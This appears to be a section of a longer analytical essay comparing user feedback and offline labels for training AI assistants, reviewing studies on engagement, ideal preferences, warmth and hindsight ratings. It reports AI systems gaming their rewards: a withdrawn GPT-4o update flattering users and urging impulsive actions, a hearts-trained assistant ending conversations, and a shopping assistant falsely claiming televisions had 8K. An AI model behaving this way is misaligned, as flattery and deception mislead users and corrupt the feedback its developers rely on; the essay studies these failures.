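A company could avoid any aspirational skew in offline labels by learning from what users do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why that can fail even if the company cares only about its users' welfare. It compares the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

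In their model, a person looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. A deliberate part of her mind, system 2, weighs costs and benefits, while an impulsive part, system 1, sometimes carries her on to the next item regardless. Three quantities describe the content:

- **Value, v:** the average benefit of an item while she still has a use for more.
- **Span, q:** the chance, after each item, that she still has a use for more.
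- **Moreishness, p:** the chance that an item draws her into the next one on impulse.

Each item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. On average she sees 1/(1 − q) items that she has a use for, followed by p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. This gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If her expected welfare is negative, she stays away and both figures are zero. The numbers below are invented, with W set to 1.

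| Content | v | q | p | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Useful for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Slower to deliver | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

All three changes double the length of the session, so a company that measures only length can't tell them apart. One doubles the user's welfare and the other two halve it. If the company keeps making the content more moreish, sessions grow to 15 items, at which point her welfare is zero. Any further increase makes her quit.

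Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can fail to be the best for the user in only two ways, which the last two rows illustrate. Either it is more moreish than the best content, or it has a longer span but a lower value per item. They also prove that if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising engagement brings welfare close to its maximum.

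Some uses of a chat assistant probably meet that condition better than others. A person who wants a table reformatted has little temptation to continue afterward, but someone chatting for company late at night may be very tempted. An assistant that spreads a short explanation over ten messages would resemble the last row, where the user stays because she hasn't yet got what she wanted.

The model rests on a disputed normative assumption, that system 2's preferences are what the person really wants. It also describes feeds, where the next item arrives with little effort, whereas a chat user usually has to write another message. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a check that would be useful for either product. The company could survey users after their sessions to see whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length. It could also ask how long they had wanted to stay.

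### Recommending what people ideally want to read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built recommendations on people's stated ideals. They first showed 898 people social media posts of 52 news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They used these answers to train models that predicted both preferences for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

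In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 articles. The researchers then recommended one of the remaining ten, chosen by the "actual" model, by the "ideal" model or at random. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. The table covers the 2,504 participants for whom the two models' recommendations differed. All figures except those in the first row are averages on seven-point scales.

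| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Participants who got the ideal recommendation also said they would pay about 19 percent more per month for the service. A company that chose between the algorithms by counting clicks would have picked the one that left people feeling less well served.

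Participants gave their ratings right after reading, so the ratings don't show whether anyone's finances improved. A participant who thinks she should read about saving may also think she should say it helped her. Everyone also had to read the recommended article, even people who had declined it, whereas users of a real website wouldn't benefit from an article they skipped. However, Khambatta and colleagues found that the benefits were no smaller among people who had declined.

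The ideals in this experiment were the participants' own, and the models made a separate prediction for each person. The results therefore support asking users what they would ideally like from an assistant, but they give much less support for trusting strangers' labels, which might express ideals the user doesn't share.

### When OpenAI added thumbs ratings

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025 flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

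The update included the new reward based on thumbs ratings, as well as changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the problem, because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

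Offline labels may have been restraining users' taste for flattery. That would fit the high share of thumbs up that Sharma and colleagues found for conversations in which Claude took over. This is unconfirmed, because OpenAI did not say what its primary signal consisted of or report how the same update behaved without the thumbs reward.

Offline judgment was not a reliable safeguard either. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but those who raised concerns worried more about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

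In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects the thumbs reward was too easy to exploit. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, especially if that person is a user. If Schulman is right, the detachment that might lead labelers to favor aspirational responses also protects against flattery. The protection can't be complete, because in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who only imagined a conflict also preferred flattering answers.

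### When Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues describe a more controlled trial at Meta. They combined their reward model for hearts with one for helpfulness and one for safety, then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). They randomly assigned each user to one version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
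|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Even the larger gain is only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and the increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Its answers stayed about the same length because the researchers had made sure beforehand that length had little effect on the reward model's scores.

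Users tend to be grateful when they sign off and often give a heart then, so training on hearts produced an assistant that tried to end conversations. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the heaviest weight on hearts said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. An engagement reward might instead have produced an assistant that kept people talking.

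The helpfulness scores came from a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons, so the trial comes close to comparing offline labels with a signal from actual use. Training on hearts lowered the helpfulness score. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, and they attribute the drop to the limited amount of training, in which more weight on one goal leaves less for the others. The drop therefore need not mean that annotators and users disagree about what is helpful. Hearts did conflict with safety, but the safety reward model was trained on annotators' labels of safety violations, so that conflict reflects rules about harmful content at least as much as any preference for caution.

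### Liking an assistant less and wanting it more

A single reaction can also mislead because people's feelings change with repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in a relationship.

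In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A company that asked for preferences on the first day would have greatly overestimated how much users would keep liking warmth, but it would still have picked the version they found more engaging at the end.

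Signs of attachment went the other way. Participants with warm versions said they would be sadder to lose the conversations, and this sadness grew faster among them over the month. Most of the growth came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. The warm-version group was also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Yet four weeks with a warm version rather than a cold one had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

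About 23 percent of participants came to like their AI less while growing sadder at the thought of losing it. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of liking from wanting, which psychologists associate with dependence. Some people would show this pattern by chance because individual ratings fluctuate, so the comparison between warm and cold versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

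The trial gives reason to distrust any label collected in one sitting, whether it comes from a rater or a user. Switching from paid raters to users would not solve the problem if the company still asked after the first conversation. Counting return visits as approval might make the problem worse, because people can return to something they enjoy less and less. It is uncertain how far the result applies to ordinary assistants, but the researchers estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

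### Asking again when the outcome is known

One remedy is to collect the rating later. In *RLHS*, researchers trained shopping assistants on judgments from a larger AI model playing a customer. The simulated customer judged one assistant's advice right after the conversation, and the other's only after learning whether the product it had bought met its needs.

The assistant trained on immediate judgments learned to mislead. When a customer needed a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer had it, this assistant claimed that two did. The one trained with hindsight admitted that none did. The researchers argue that an assistant can inflate a customer's forecast but cannot change whether the television turns out to be 8K.

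The table gives the results of their test on 200 people, who had to find a product with a particular feature.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so they didn't reflect the difference in regret. Training with hindsight also made the assistant somewhat more truthful on tests unrelated to shopping.

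This is strong evidence that hindsight can discourage deception, at least in a simple setting where one fact decides whether the advice was good. It is weaker evidence about want and should options, because the customers chose badly after the assistant lied to them, while a student who picks the finished solution may know exactly what she is giving up. To apply the method to the student, a developer would have to simulate what she learns from each answer, and errors in that simulation could introduce another bias. The simulated customer is also an offline judge, so the experiment improved detached labels by adding information about outcomes, not by replacing them with users' choices.

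Real users can supply delayed ratings too, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues showed with their browser extension. Participants revised their ratings mostly because they had tried or checked the advice. One found that an AI-written recipe was confusing to follow and made less food than she expected. Another raised his accuracy rating after reading several papers on the subject. Later ratings can therefore contain information that neither a rater nor a user has when the response is given.

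But the researchers obtained both ratings for fewer than half of the conversations they recorded, and they did not train a model on the ratings. Most of the conversations were about homework, where two days is often too soon to know whether an answer helped, because a student may not find out until the exam.
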